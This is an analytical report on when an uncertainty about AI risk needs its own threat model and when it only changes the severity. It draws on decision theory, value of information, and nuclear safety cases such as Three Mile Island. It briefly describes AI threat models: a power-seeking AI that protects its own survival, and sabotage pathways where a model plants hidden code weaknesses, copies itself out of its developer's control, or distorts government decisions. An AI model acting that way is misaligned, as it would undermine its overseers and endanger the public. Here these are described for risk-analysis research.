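# When an uncertainty about AI risk needs its own threat model and when it only changes the severity

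## What is a threat model, and what is the alternative to writing another one?

AI risk analysts try to work out, mostly in advance, how AI systems could cause serious harm, how likely each harm is and what would prevent it. AI companies do this work on their own products, and government institutes, academics and non-profit groups do it too. Most of the events they worry about have never happened, so they cannot be sure who will try to misuse a system, whether it will behave as its makers intended, or how fast things would go wrong.

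An analyst can handle each of these unknowns in two ways. One is to write a separate account of how the harm comes about under each possibility, with its own causes, tests and safeguards. The other is to keep a single account and change only its estimates of how bad or how probable the harm is. AI researchers usually call an account of how a harm comes about a threat model, a term they borrowed from computer security.

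### Risk as a list of scenarios

Much of modern risk analysis goes back to a definition that two American engineering consultants proposed when nuclear power was the main subject of dispute. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, argued that anyone who asks about a risk is asking three things: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. One answer to all three is a triplet. It consists of a scenario *s* (a course of events that ends in harm), its probability *p*, and its consequence *x*, the measure of damage, or severity. The risk is the whole set of answers:

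R = {⟨s_i, p_i, x_i⟩}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick disliked the popular formula "probability times consequence". It gives the same result for a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people and the certainty of killing one person, though hardly anyone would treat them alike. So they kept the list of scenarios. To summarise it, they sorted the scenarios by damage, added up the probabilities starting from the worst, and drew a curve showing the chance of damage at or above each level.

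How long should the list be? Kaplan and Garrick conceded that their scenarios "are really categories of scenarios". Their example was a broken pipe in a reactor, which covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage. Suppose an analyst writes the pipe break down once, and a colleague divides it in two (the figures are invented):

| List | Scenario | Chance per year | Damage |
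|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Pipe break | 1 in 100 | $10 million |
| Fine | Small break | 9 in 1,000 | $1 million |
| Fine | Large break | 1 in 1,000 | $91 million |

Both lists imply an average loss of $100,000 a year, but only the second shows a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing more than $50 million. The colleague could keep dividing the categories by the location of the pipe or the cause of the crack. The definition sets no limit on this, since Kaplan and Garrick asked only that the categories not overlap.

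An analyst who wants to divide a scenario further needs a reason other than completeness, because one extra row can make even a very coarse list logically complete. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a large American government assessment of nuclear accidents, had complained that the true list of scenarios is infinite, so any analysis must miss some. Kaplan and Garrick answered by adding a row called "other" for everything nobody had thought of. They proposed to estimate its probability as they would for any other row, counting as evidence the fact that no such event had yet occurred. The row makes the list complete even if that estimate is poor.

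Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, later drew the same material as a tree. The tree starts from the "as-planned" scenario, in which nothing goes wrong. An initiating event takes the system off that course, and the possibilities then branch repeatedly until each reaches an end state. Branches that started from different events can reach the same end state, so the same harm can come about by different routes.

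Analysts usually choose one harmful scenario as the base case and measure variations from it, rather than working out every branch in full. *Risk Assessment*, a set of Norwegian lecture slides by Haugen and Rausand, distinguishes a few kinds of base case. A reference scenario represents a set of accidents that analysts consider likely. The worst credible scenario has the most serious consequences that anyone finds plausible, and the worst case has the most serious that are physically possible, however improbable. An analyst who starts from the worst credible scenario will mostly adjust severity downwards, so it helps to know which kind of base case an AI risk assessment uses.

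### What people mean by "threat model"

Security engineers and AI researchers use the term "threat model" differently, though its meaning is somewhat more settled than that of "risk". The Society for Risk Analysis once set up a committee to define "risk", and the committee gave up after four years.

In computer security, a threat model centres on an attacker. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), written for the engineers who design the Internet's protocols, defines a threat model as a description of the capabilities an attacker is assumed to have, including information, computing power and control of the system. The model identifies the threats that matter and explicitly rules others out of scope. In the paper's own model of the Internet, the attacker controls nearly everything between two computers and can read, delete, alter or forge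 any message on the way. The model assumes that the attacker has not compromised the two computers themselves, because protecting a conversation is extraordinarily difficult when the attacker already controls one of them.

Threat models exclude some attacks for a practical reason. *The Internet Threat Model*, part of a textbook on encrypted connections, argues that designers who never decide which attacks to ignore get stuck trying to counter everything. But exclusions can become outdated. *RFC 3552 additions* (Arkko and Farrell, 2020) revisits the 2003 guidelines and suggests that a threat model limited to communications may no longer fit today's Internet.

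Security practitioners also tie threat models closely to action. Fifteen of them wrote the Threat Modeling Manifesto, whose section *What is threat modeling?* reduces the work to four questions. A team asks what it is building, how that could fail, how it will respond, and whether its response was good enough. Kaplan and Garrick have no counterpart to the third question, although they also insisted that risk analysis exists to inform a decision.

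AI researchers have mostly stopped requiring a threat model to include an attacker. *Threat Models (AI)*, a reference page on an AI safety forum, defines a threat model as a story of how a particular risk plays out. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, asks for a more rigorous exploration of the particular mechanisms by which AI could lead to catastrophe. In Bales's example, several lesser harms, such as disinformation and concentrated wealth, make one another worse without anyone having to intend it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) makes a sensible but less common distinction. It reserves "threat modeling" for cases that usually involve an adversary who means to do harm, and uses "risk modeling" for the wider job of tracing the steps from a hazard (the source of the danger) to the harm, then estimating likelihood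 and severity.

In this broader usage, a threat model describes who or what causes a particular harm, by which steps, and under what conditions. It usually covers more than a single row in Kaplan and Garrick's list, because it groups many scenarios that share a mechanism.

In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, divides a threat model into two parts. The development model explains how people come to build a very powerful AI system, and the risk model explains how that system then causes an existential catastrophe. Both parts have to be about the same kind of system.

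Shah shows what goes wrong when one half is missing. One example is the old worry about a "utility maximizer", an AI that pursues a single measure of success as far as it can and therefore seeks power, resources and its own survival. The risk model is clear enough to suggest remedies, such as making the system optimise less hard or having it learn its goal from human behaviour. But without an account of how anyone would come to build such an AI, Shah can't say how likely it is. Shah also finds it plausible that powerful AI could grow out of language models or deep reinforcement learning (training a neural network by trial and reward), but neither route suggests a remedy until somebody explains what the danger is.

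Shah's own threat model is "bad generalization". Developers train neural networks on many tasks, and the networks acquire general skills. Then the world changes, for instance because of a pandemic. The networks adapt competently and continue to have large effects, but they no longer do what people want. Shah counts language models and reinforcement learning as two instances of this threat model. The proposed remedies are the same for both, and include inspecting what concepts a network has learned and deliberately searching for inputs on which it generalises badly.

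In *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022), a DeepMind team applied the two-part scheme to other people's work. The team criticized Joseph Carlsmith's well-known report on power-seeking AI for lacking a development model, which made it hard to derive concrete research questions. But they suspected that Ajeya Cotra's much more specific account contained more detail about training than it needed, because any method that produced a competent, creative planner would pose a similar threat. They welcomed more detail where it helped researchers decide what to work on, which is close to a view about when to divide a threat model and when to leave it alone.

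### Splitting and folding

We can split an uncertainty, which means analysing its possibilities, or branches, as separate threat models, or fold it, which means treating them as one threat model with variable severity. In the triplet notation, splitting replaces one scenario *s* with two, each with its own *p* and *x*, while folding keeps *s* and changes *p* or *x*. This report calls either change a "severity adjustment", although strictly only *x* is severity.

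An analyst can fold an uncertainty into an existing threat model without knowing the numbers, by using a range as wide as the evidence requires. In the fuller version of their definition, Kaplan and Garrick replaced the single probability with a curve showing how confident the analyst is in each possible frequency, and allowed a similar curve for damage.

The number of attackers is an easy case for folding. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks out of four quantities: how many actors make a given type of attack, how often each tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. Suppose 50 criminal groups make 4 attempts each, 2% of attempts succeed, and a success costs the victim $5 million. That is 4 successful attacks and $20 million a year. If there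 turn out to be 100 groups, the figure is $40 million. A safeguard that halves the success rate halves the damage in both cases. It prevents more harm in the second and may justify a bigger budget, but the developer is still dealing with the same sort of people doing the same thing. (The word "same" matters. If the extra groups had different skills or targets, the multiplication would hide it.)

Now suppose we don't know where the attacker gets the model. A criminal usually uses it through the developer's service, where the developer can filter each exchange and block dangerous ones. But a thief who has copied the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can run it on other machines without those filters, so improving them does nothing. Better security around the weights before the theft would have helped.

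An analyst could still force the theft into the first calculation by setting the filters' effect to zero and raising the success rate. The resulting damage figure might be right, but a developer who saw only that it had risen could easily conclude that the filters needed more work.

### Pathways, and why the choice matters

Between writing a new threat model and only changing the severity of an existing one, there is a third option, which is to add a pathway to an existing threat model. The AI company Anthropic covers four threat models in its *Risk Report* (February 2026). One is sabotage, in which an AI system with wide access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's work or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic examines eight pathways, or distinct routes to the harm, within this threat model. For example, the model might plant hidden weaknesses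 in code for the benefit of future misaligned models, copy itself out of the company's control and operate on its own, or distort decisions inside a major government. Anthropic discusses each pathway separately, but they share a definition, a body of evidence about the model's goals and abilities, and a single overall rating, "very low but not negligible".

By listing pathways, a developer can keep track of different routes to harm without analysing each one in full. Anthropic does something similar for chemical and biological weapons of known types. It discusses "threat variants" inside one threat model and lists filters and controls against weight theft as separate protections. A developer can therefore recognise that stolen weights need a different safeguard without writing a separate threat model for theft. This is enough if the pathway gets the attention its safeguard needs, but that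 is easier to overlook when eight pathways share one rating.

Which threat model a danger is put under most immediately affects how it is tested. For sabotage, Anthropic looks for signs of dangerous goals. For known chemical and biological weapons, it pays outsiders to find ways past its filters. For automated research, it tracks how much research and development its models can do. If analysts put a danger under the wrong threat model, they will use the tests designed for that threat model, and an AI system may pass them for reasons unrelated to whether it is safe.

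Who is responsible can also change. Work on filters requires different skills from work on protecting weights, and Anthropic has both a Safeguards team and a Security team. Responsibility is less clear outside the company. Touzet and colleagues say governments have yet to settle who should model AI risks and who should audit the results. Threat models also influence funding, at least in research. The DeepMind reviewers judged each threat model by how well it helped them come up with alignment projects and choose among them.

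None of this shows that more threat models are better. The Threat Modeling Manifesto favours several representations of a system because no single view is ideal and different views may reveal different problems. Murray and colleagues, who have to quantify every step, point out that the space of risks is vast and that not all scenarios can or need to be modelled. They combine types of actor, target and method of attack and keep the most relevant combinations. Both positions are reasonable, but an analyst can't use either to decide when an uncertainty about AI risk needs its own threat model and when it is enough to keep the base case and change the severity.

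## When does a split change what should be done?

A split is useful to developers and governments if it would change which intervention they choose; otherwise, it mostly adds length. Two branches can belong in one threat model if they would choose the same intervention for both, even if the branches look very different or differ a hundredfold in severity.

Operations researchers reached a similar standard for a practical reason. A company planning a delivery network can generate more scenarios for future demand than its computers can handle, so it has to merge some. The usual method is to merge scenarios that resemble each other. In *Problem-Driven Scenario Clustering in Stochastic Optimization*, Keutchayan, Ortmann and Rei (2021) instead merge scenarios when each available decision costs about the same in all of them. They point out that a planner loses nothing by merging two very different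 scenarios if every decision costs exactly the same in both. So people who face the same uncertainty may need different lists because they have different decisions to make. A government that can only fund research and a company that can only change its product might reasonably split AI risks differently.

### When only the severity differs

Let L(a,s) stand for the loss, meaning the harm that remains, if a developer chooses intervention *a* and branch *s* turns out to be true. Each branch has a probability p(s). The expected loss of an intervention is an average over the branches:

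E[L(a)] = Σ_s p(s) · L(a,s)

The best intervention is the one that makes this smallest. An analyst who folds the branches together assumes something more:

L(a,s) = k(s) · L(a)

Here L(a) is the loss in the base case and k(s) is a multiplier for severity. In the earlier example of 50 or 100 criminal groups, k is 1 or 2. Putting the second equation into the first gives

E[L(a)] = K · L(a), where K = Σ_s p(s) · k(s)

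K is the same for every intervention, so it can't change their ranking. If the interventions cost the same, the analyst could be wrong about K by a factor of ten and still choose the right one.

K does affect how much to spend. Suppose a cheap safeguard costs 10 and removes 40% of the loss, while an expensive one costs 35 and removes 60%, with costs and losses in the same units. If the loss without any safeguard is 100, the cost plus the remaining loss is 70 with the cheap safeguard and 75 with the expensive one. If the loss is 300, the totals are 190 and 155. The expensive safeguard is better once the loss exceeds 125. Severity alone can therefore change the recommendation when costs differ, but the analyst doesn't need a second threat model to get it right, only a better estimate of the loss.

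The assumption of a common multiplier is also stricter than necessary. If one intervention is best in every branch, it is best on average too, whatever the probabilities. If its effectiveness varies between branches, an analyst who folds them into one threat model will still choose the right intervention, but will misjudge its benefit and perhaps how much to spend on it.

### An example where folding leads to the wrong choice

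A split changes what should be done when the effectiveness of interventions differs so much between branches that the best intervention in one is not the best in another. For example, a developer might fear that criminals will use its AI model to build a weapon, but not know how they will get access to it.

In branch A (probability 0.8), the criminals use the developer's own service. In branch B (probability 0.2), they steal the model's weights, and nobody can then watch them or cut them off. If the developer does nothing, the loss is 100 in A and 300 in B. The developer can afford only one of two interventions, which cost the same. Intervention X improves the filters on the service, which cuts the loss by 60% in A but only 5% in B, where the thieves avoid the filters. Intervention Y takes dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it well. This cuts the loss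 by 40% in A and 50% in B.

Without any intervention, the expected loss is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 300 = 140. An analyst who folds treats theft as a more severe version of ordinary misuse and applies the effectiveness figures from A to both. X would then remove 60% of the expected loss, or 84, and Y would remove 40%, or 56, so the filters seem much better.

Working out each branch separately reverses the result:

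| Intervention | Loss removed in A | Loss removed in B | Expected, folded | Expected, branch by branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (filters) | 60 | 15 | 84 | 51 |
| Y (training data) | 40 | 150 | 56 | 62 |

The last column is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 15 = 51 for X and 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 150 = 62 for Y, so the analyst gives up 11 by choosing X. Keutchayan and colleagues call this kind of shortfall the implementation error. It is the loss from carrying out a simplified problem's best decision in the full problem. The error is zero whenever the simplified problem leads to the right decision, even if its numbers are crude.

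### The break-even probability

The better choice depends on how likely theft is. If *q* is the probability of theft (B), the filters (X) remove 60 − 45*q* and the training data option (Y) removes 40 + 110*q*. These are equal when *q* = 20/155, or about 13%. The developer should choose the filters below that probability and the training data option above it.

Experts can disagree widely about a probability and still recommend the same thing. Two experts who put theft at 20% and 70% do so, while two at 10% and 15% recommend different things because the break-even point lies between their estimates. If everyone put theft at 5%, the analyst who folded the branches together would have chosen correctly, though partly by luck. A split therefore matters only if the ranking of options changes between branches and the probability of the less likely branch is above the break-even point, or close enough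 that reasonable people could put it on either side.

Choosing Y when A is true forgoes 20, the difference between 60 and 40. Choosing X when B is true forgoes 135. The break-even probability, 20/155, is the first loss divided by the sum of the two. Electrical engineers use the same quantities to shorten lists of scenarios for running power grids. *Problem-Driven Scenario Reduction Framework for Power System Stochastic Operation* (2024) defines the opportunity cost of letting one scenario represent another as the extra loss from using the first one's best decision in the second. Adding the opportunity costs in both directions gives a "distance" between the scenarios, which is 155 for A and B.

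It matters which branch the analyst takes as the base case, because mistaking theft for ordinary misuse is nearly seven times as bad as the reverse mistake. If the analyst had started from theft and carried over its effectiveness figures, X would have appeared to remove 7 and Y 70. Both figures are wrong, but they would still have led the analyst to choose Y, which is the right choice.

Hewitt, Ortmann and Rei (2018), in *Decision-Based Scenario Clustering for Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, proposed grouping scenarios by the decisions they lead to, and the method has done well on problems where a computer can check the results. Dan Dije, Djeumou Fomeni and colleagues (2026), in *A scenario-cluster-based and enhanced progressive hedging algorithm*, tested a version based on opportunity cost on 800 artificial problems, in which a planner must choose items for a limited space before knowing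 their weights and profits. Their fastest method, which uses one representative scenario per group, came on average within an estimated 2.4% of an upper limit on the best possible result. But they could compute the value of any decision in any scenario, while AI risk analysts have to estimate those values, often from very little evidence.

### What is it worth to find out which branch is true?

If the developer could learn the branch before acting, it would choose X in A and Y in B. That would remove 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 150 = 78, compared with 62 for the best choice without knowing the branch, so the information is worth 16.

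This idea has been part of decision analysis since the 1960s. Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), treated the value of information together with opportunity loss, and Howard (1966), in *Information value theory*, argued that one can put a number on the elimination or reduction of any uncertainty. For perfect information the formula is

VPI = min_a Σ_s p(s) · L(a,s) − Σ_s p(s) · min_a L(a,s)

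In the first term, the developer chooses one action and averages its loss over the branches; in the second, it learns the branch before choosing. The formula counts the loss that remains, so the example gives 78 − 62 = 16. (Counting the loss removed gives the same two numbers, because they happen to add up to 140.) *Meeting 11*, a set of statistics lecture notes from Linköping University, provides a way to check this result, since it states that the value of perfect information equals the expected opportunity loss of the best available action. Y is the wrong choice only in A, where it leaves 20 more loss than the best action would, so its expected opportunity loss is 0.8 × 20 = 16.

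If the same intervention is best in every branch, the formula gives zero because information has value only when it changes the decision, as Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) explain in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*. An uncertainty about severity alone can therefore be very large and still not be worth resolving, at least for choosing among interventions of equal cost. In the example, the value of learning which branch is true peaks at about 17 when theft is at its break-even probability and falls to just over 1 when the probability of theft is 1%.

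Epidemiologists have applied these formulas to a real disagreement about severity. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, research groups published vastly different projections, which led to a long argument about whether such models were useful. In *Essential information*, Li, Bjørnstad and colleagues (2017) re-ran 37 of the models on an imaginary population of 10,000 people. Without intervention, the projected number of cases ranged from 184 to 9,887. They then tried five interventions in each model, assuming each changed its target by 30%.

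The rankings varied much less than the case numbers. Reducing transmission at funerals was the best intervention in 22 of the 37 models and in the top two in 29. Reducing transmission in the community was best in 10 and in the top two in 33. Health officials could have expected to cut cases by 11% by resolving every difference between the models. Nine of those 11 percentage points came from knowing the right model structure, meaning whether a model represented hospitals and funerals as separate places where people catch the disease. Knowing whether the outbreak would be large or small accounted for only about 1 point. The public argument was mainly about severity, but the choice of intervention depended more on how the disease spread.

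The 11% figure depends on one set of assumptions, which is rather favourable to folding. Many of the models had no separate category for funerals or hospitals, so Li and colleagues had to approximate some interventions, which they acknowledge may have affected the comparison. The ranking also changed with the interventions' effectiveness. If officials could halve community transmission, that became the best option in 32 models. A follow-up, *Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control*, also varied the effectiveness and cost of the interventions. In that study, the right information could cut expected cases by more than half, and the ranking depended partly on the budget.

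### Can anyone tell the branches apart in time?

If the same intervention is best in every branch, the analyst can fold the branches into one threat model. Otherwise, the next question is whether the developer will know which branch it is in, in time to act on it.

If it will, the developer should prepare for both branches and look for evidence that separates them. That search is worth at most the value of perfect information, and real evidence is imperfect. Suppose an investigation into whether criminals could steal the weights gives the right answer 90% of the time in either branch. The developer would follow its findings, and the investigation would be worth about 12. If it were right only 60% of the time, even a reassuring answer would leave the probability of theft at 14%, above the break-even point. The developer would choose Y whatever the investigators reported, so the investigation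 would be worth nothing for this decision.

Good evidence can also arrive too late to use. A developer can improve its filters at any point, but it has to remove dangerous material before it trains the model. If it discovers a theft after release, it knows for certain which branch it is in but can no longer choose Y. Waiting for evidence also allows further loss when harm is already under way. *Control fast or control smart*, a paper about invading diseases, describes "real options" methods, which put a value on waiting before starting to control an outbreak. In the weapons example, if a delay allowed more than 16 of additional loss, that loss would exceed the value of even perfect information, and the developer should go ahead with Y.

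If nobody can tell the branches apart in time, the developer has to choose one plan for both. A mix of interventions may be best if returns diminish quickly enough. Suppose the developer gives half the budget to each intervention, and each works on whatever loss the other leaves. If half the money buys half the effect, the mix removes about 51 of the loss, no better than filters alone. If it buys 70% of the effect, because the first improvements are the easiest, the mix removes about 69, more than either intervention alone. Li and colleagues evaluated their Ebola interventions one at a time but wrote that researchers should also study combinations.

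The best plan may also be an intervention that is not the best in any branch. Imagine a third option, Z, that removes 45% of the loss in both A and B. Filters beat it in A and the training data beats it in B, yet on average it removes 63, slightly more than Y. An analyst who folded would have rejected it, since 63 looks poor beside the 84 credited to the filters. For this reason it isn't enough to find the best intervention in each branch and compare only those. (Some decision-makers would also look at the worst outcome, especially when they can't agree on probabilities.)

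Branches that nobody can distinguish may therefore still need separate analysis, even though the developer ends up with a single plan. They don't need separate monitoring, because there is no observable difference to track.

### Isn't a correct average enough?

A decision theorist could object that none of this requires a split. The best intervention has the lowest expected loss, which is an average, so a person who averages correctly will choose Y over X without writing a second threat model.

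This is true, but effectiveness has to be multiplied by loss within each branch before averaging. An analyst who notices that filters work badly against thieves might instead average the effectiveness figures by probability, which gives 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 5% = 49% for X and 42% for Y. With an expected loss of 140, X would then appear to prevent about 69 and Y about 59, so the analyst still chooses the filters. But the filters fail in the branch where the loss is greatest. Weighting by each branch's share of the expected loss gives about 36% for X and 44% for Y, so Y prevents more of the loss.

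In a related example from public health, Jackson and colleagues modelled how many strokes a city would avoid each year if it halved air pollution from transport. They got 329 using a single best estimate for each uncertain input, and 375 when they averaged the results over the whole range of inputs. The figures differ because the model isn't linear, so the result for average inputs is not the average result. This changes the estimated size of the benefit, but it would change a decision only if the threshold for acting lay between the two figures.

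To average correctly, the analyst needs to know how well each intervention works in each branch, such as how well filters work against a thief. This analysis is most of what a split requires, so whether the result appears under its own heading or as a pathway in an existing threat model is mostly a matter of presentation.

When data are scarce, experts can fill in the table of L(a,s). Runge, Converse and Lyons (2011), in *Which uncertainty?*, studied a failing wildlife population with several dozen possible explanations for the failure, many of which required very different responses. A panel of experts set out the hypotheses and weighted them. The panel then predicted how the population would respond to each strategy under each hypothesis, and these predictions serve as the table's entries. The researchers used them to identify a preferred strategy and estimate how much they could learn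 from each strategy. Averaging the predictions across hypotheses supports only one choice, so a manager who later learned that one hypothesis was correct would need the separate predictions to know what to do next.

### The same distinction in medicine

Medical statisticians call it an "interaction" when the effect of a treatment depends on another characteristic, such as the patient's age. The interaction is "qualitative" or "crossover" if it changes the ranking of treatments, so that one is better for some patients and the alternative is better for others. In a non-crossover interaction, the size of the benefit varies but the same treatment is always better. Gail and Simon (1985) considered non-crossover interactions usually less important for treatment, and they developed a statistical test for crossover interactions.

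*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) recounts a trial of two therapies for breast cancer, only one of which included the drug tamoxifen. Among patients under 50 with low levels of progesterone receptors, the proportion free of disease after three years was 16 percentage points higher without tamoxifen. In the other three groups, defined by age and receptor level, it was about 11, 5 and 15 points higher with the drug. A doctor who looked only at the average of the four groups would see a lead of about 4 points for tamoxifen and might prescribe it to everyone.

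VanderWeele and Knol add that a reversal matters even with unlimited resources, because the wrong treatment harms some patients. A difference in the size of the effect matters mainly when resources are scarce. In their example, a drug raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group and from 4% to 10% in another. The drug multiplies the cure rate by 2.5 in both groups, but 100 doses would cure three extra people in the first and six in the second, so a doctor with only 100 doses should give them to the second. The comparison with AI is imperfect because both groups of patients exist, and a doctor can usually tell which one a patient belongs to, whereas only one branch of an uncertainty may be true. But a developer who expects both ordinary misuse and theft, and has too few staff to deal fully with both, is in much the same position as the doctor.

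Reversals are also hard to establish from data. In *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction*, Boos, Brownie and Zhang (1996) consider a trial at ten medical centres that is large enough for an 80% chance of detecting the average benefit. They calculate that if the treatment does harm at two of the centres, Gail and Simon's test would have at most a 35% chance of detecting the reversal. Doctors could easily run such a trial, find no significant reversal and wrongly conclude that the variation was unimportant.

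Boos and colleagues also describe a treatment that helps half the groups and does nothing for the rest. The treatment is never worse than a placebo, so there is no reversal, but they argue that doctors would still want to know why half the patients got no benefit. Filters are a similar case when weights are stolen. If an analyst compares them only with having no filters, they are never the worse option, so the ranking doesn't change. It changes only when the analyst adds an intervention that works against theft. The analyst can't wait for a trial to reveal this change, because the AI catastrophes in question have never happened, so the evidence for it has to come mostly from understanding how each intervention works.

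## What happened when nuclear engineers and pandemic planners folded different dangers together?

Nuclear engineers have been making this kind of judgement for about fifty years, and they too have had few disasters to learn from. A reactor can go wrong in too many ways to study each one separately, so engineers have to decide which accidents to analyse together. British officials faced a similar decision when they planned for epidemics. Both groups relied on a base case that differed from the danger they met, and public investigations later reconstructed what happened in unusual detail.

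### How engineers decide which accidents to group

Engineers estimate the risk from a reactor with a probabilistic safety assessment, a much larger version of Kaplan and Garrick's list of scenarios. Tracing every initiating event, such as a burst pipe or a power cut, to its consequences would take too long, so they group the events and trace each group once.

The IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives the rule for this in the 2024 edition of its guide to such assessments. Events belong in one group only if they are the same, or very similar, in all of these respects:

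- how the accident progresses;
- the "success criteria", meaning the least that each safety system must do to prevent damage to the reactor core;
- what the event does to the safety systems themselves, since a burst pipe can also disable the emergency cooling line connected to it;
- what the operators have to do.

The list does not include the amount of harm. Engineers usually sort leaks of cooling water into large, medium and small, but they set the boundaries mainly by what the emergency cooling systems have to do in response. The IAEA also wants analysts to put some leaks in a separate category because the water escapes outside the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. It mentions that these accidents have worse consequences. This is because one of the main safeguards no longer helps, much as filters no longer help once a thief has copied a model's weights.

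Few events match exactly, so the rule allows some differences if the analyst assumes the worst and holds every event in the group to the strictest success criteria that apply to any of them. The IAEA's companion document on the quality of these assessments describes this as choosing a representative event that needs at least as much mitigation as the others. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a similar rule. Its *RG 1.200*, a guide to acceptable risk assessments, calls for grouping events by how the plant responds and what it takes to control them, and endorses a standard from two American engineering societies, ASME and ANS, for the details.

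Treating every accident in a group as the worst one can overstate the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that small leaks happen once in 100 years of operation and large ones once in 10,000, and that the safety systems fail in 1 small leak in 1,000 and 1 large leak in 100. An analyst who assesses the two kinds separately would expect leaks to damage the core about 11 times in a million years. An analyst who groups them and treats every leak as large would expect about 101, roughly nine times as many. The plant's owner might then spend money on preventing large leaks when it would do more good elsewhere. The IAEA therefore warns against grouping events in a way that makes the analysis unduly pessimistic.

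Floods vary continuously in severity, so engineers could divide them into as many sizes as they liked. The IAEA suggests dividing them at the heights where the water reaches another piece of equipment the plant depends on. Two floods of different depths can then share an entry if they disable the same equipment, while a few extra centimetres can justify a new entry if they submerge a pump.

This is close to the criterion in the previous section, with the practical addition that grouping by the worst event only works if there is a single worst event, and there may not be. In the IAEA's example of a "high winds" group, ordinary straight winds may matter most at lower speeds, hurricanes at middle speeds and tornadoes at the highest speeds. Similarly, the accident that is hardest on a plant's pumps can be the easiest on its operators.

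### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the water supply to the steam generators failed at the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, so pressure in the cooling system rose. A relief valve on top of the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the pressure steady, opened as it should have. But it failed to close when the pressure fell, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

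A light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

Emergency pumps started automatically and sent about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. The operators watched the water level in the pressurizer, which they had been trained to keep within limits. They worried that the whole system was filling up, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. But the hole was at the top of the pressurizer and steam was forming elsewhere, so the level there could be high while the reactor as a whole was losing water.

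No instrument in the control room showed directly that the cooling water was boiling. The operators could have worked it out from the displayed pressure and temperature, but more than 100 alarms had gone off in the first few minutes, and the printer that logged them fell more than two hours behind. When the main cooling pumps began to vibrate, the operators shut those down too. According to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, by the American nuclear industry's trade association, the NEI, about half the fuel melted before cooling resumed.

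President Carter appointed a commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the accident at Three Mile Island. In its October 1979 report, *The Need for Change*, the commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the emergency pumps running. Nearly all the dangerous material stayed inside the plant, and one projection put the expected number of extra cancer deaths at 0.7 among the some two million people living within 50 miles. The accident cost at least $1 billion.

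### Why the large pipe break was a poor base case

The Commission traced part of the trouble to engineers and regulators having asked, naturally enough, what the worst possible equipment failure would be. One answer was a break in one of the huge pipes that carry cooling water. They studied that accident thoroughly, designed plants around it, and came to believe that if they could control it, they didn't need to worry much about lesser accidents.

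A large break empties the reactor so quickly that only automatic equipment can respond. A small leak develops slowly, which gives the operators time to help or to make things worse. The large break was a reasonable worst case for the equipment, and the emergency pumps at Three Mile Island did have enough capacity, but it was a very poor worst case for the operators because it required almost nothing of them. The operators at Three Mile Island turned the pumps down, so better pumps would have done little. They needed better training, clearer procedures and a more informative control room.

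The large break wasn't the worst case for every physical effect. During licensing, the plant's owner and the NRC had agreed that hydrogen would take weeks to build up to a significant amount in the containment after a large break. In the first ten hours of the actual accident, overheated metal in the core reacted with steam and produced enough hydrogen for a burn or explosion that raised the pressure in the building by 28 pounds per square inch.

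Evacuation planning had a similar weakness. The NRC required plans only for a zone around each plant, which the owner calculated from one very serious hypothetical accident. The zone covered the area where a person would receive an extremely large dose of radiation. At Three Mile Island it extended two miles. During the accident, NRC officials considered evacuating people up to 20 miles away, although far less radiation escaped than the hypothetical accident would have released. The President's Commission wanted planners to consider a variety of accidents, including smaller and more likely ones, because the right response could be evacuation, handing out potassium iodide tablets, or telling people to stay indoors.

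The Commission gave most weight to failures of people and organisations, including poor training, a confusing control room and a regulator preoccupied with its own rules. A missing scenario therefore does not fully explain the accident. The Commission suggested, only tentatively, that the focus on large breaks might explain the control room's design. Even if the plant's designers had studied small leaks for years, the operators might have made the same mistake if nobody had told them what the designers found.

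Between 1972 and 1975 Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led a team of about 60 people in estimating the risk from American reactors, at a cost of about $4 million. The NRC published the results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). The President's Commission took them to show that small leaks like the one at Three Mile Island were much more likely than the large break and could have the same consequences. By 1979 American reactors had operated for a combined total of more than 400 years, and on the study's figures such an accident should have been expected in that time. Pigford, one of the commissioners, defended the industry in a separate statement, *Supplemental view by Thomas H. Pigford*. He argued that engineers had known about this type of accident, analysed it and predicted it, so it was no reason for new fears about reactors.

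Rasmussen's team had therefore already separated the different dangers. But the NRC did not use their results systematically when it reviewed designs, and it continued to focus on large breaks. It also only required licence applicants to analyse accidents that began with a single failure, whereas two systems failed independently at Three Mile Island.

A more specific warning had come in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The water level in the pressurizer rose while the pressure fell, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency cooling. The plant escaped serious harm because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and somebody closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, wrote in a memorandum that fuel damage would have been possible, "perhaps probable",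 at full power, and he urged the company to give operators clear instructions. An NRC official and an engineer at another utility raised similar concerns, but thirteen months after the memorandum the operators at Three Mile Island still had no new instructions.

### Procedures that work without a diagnosis

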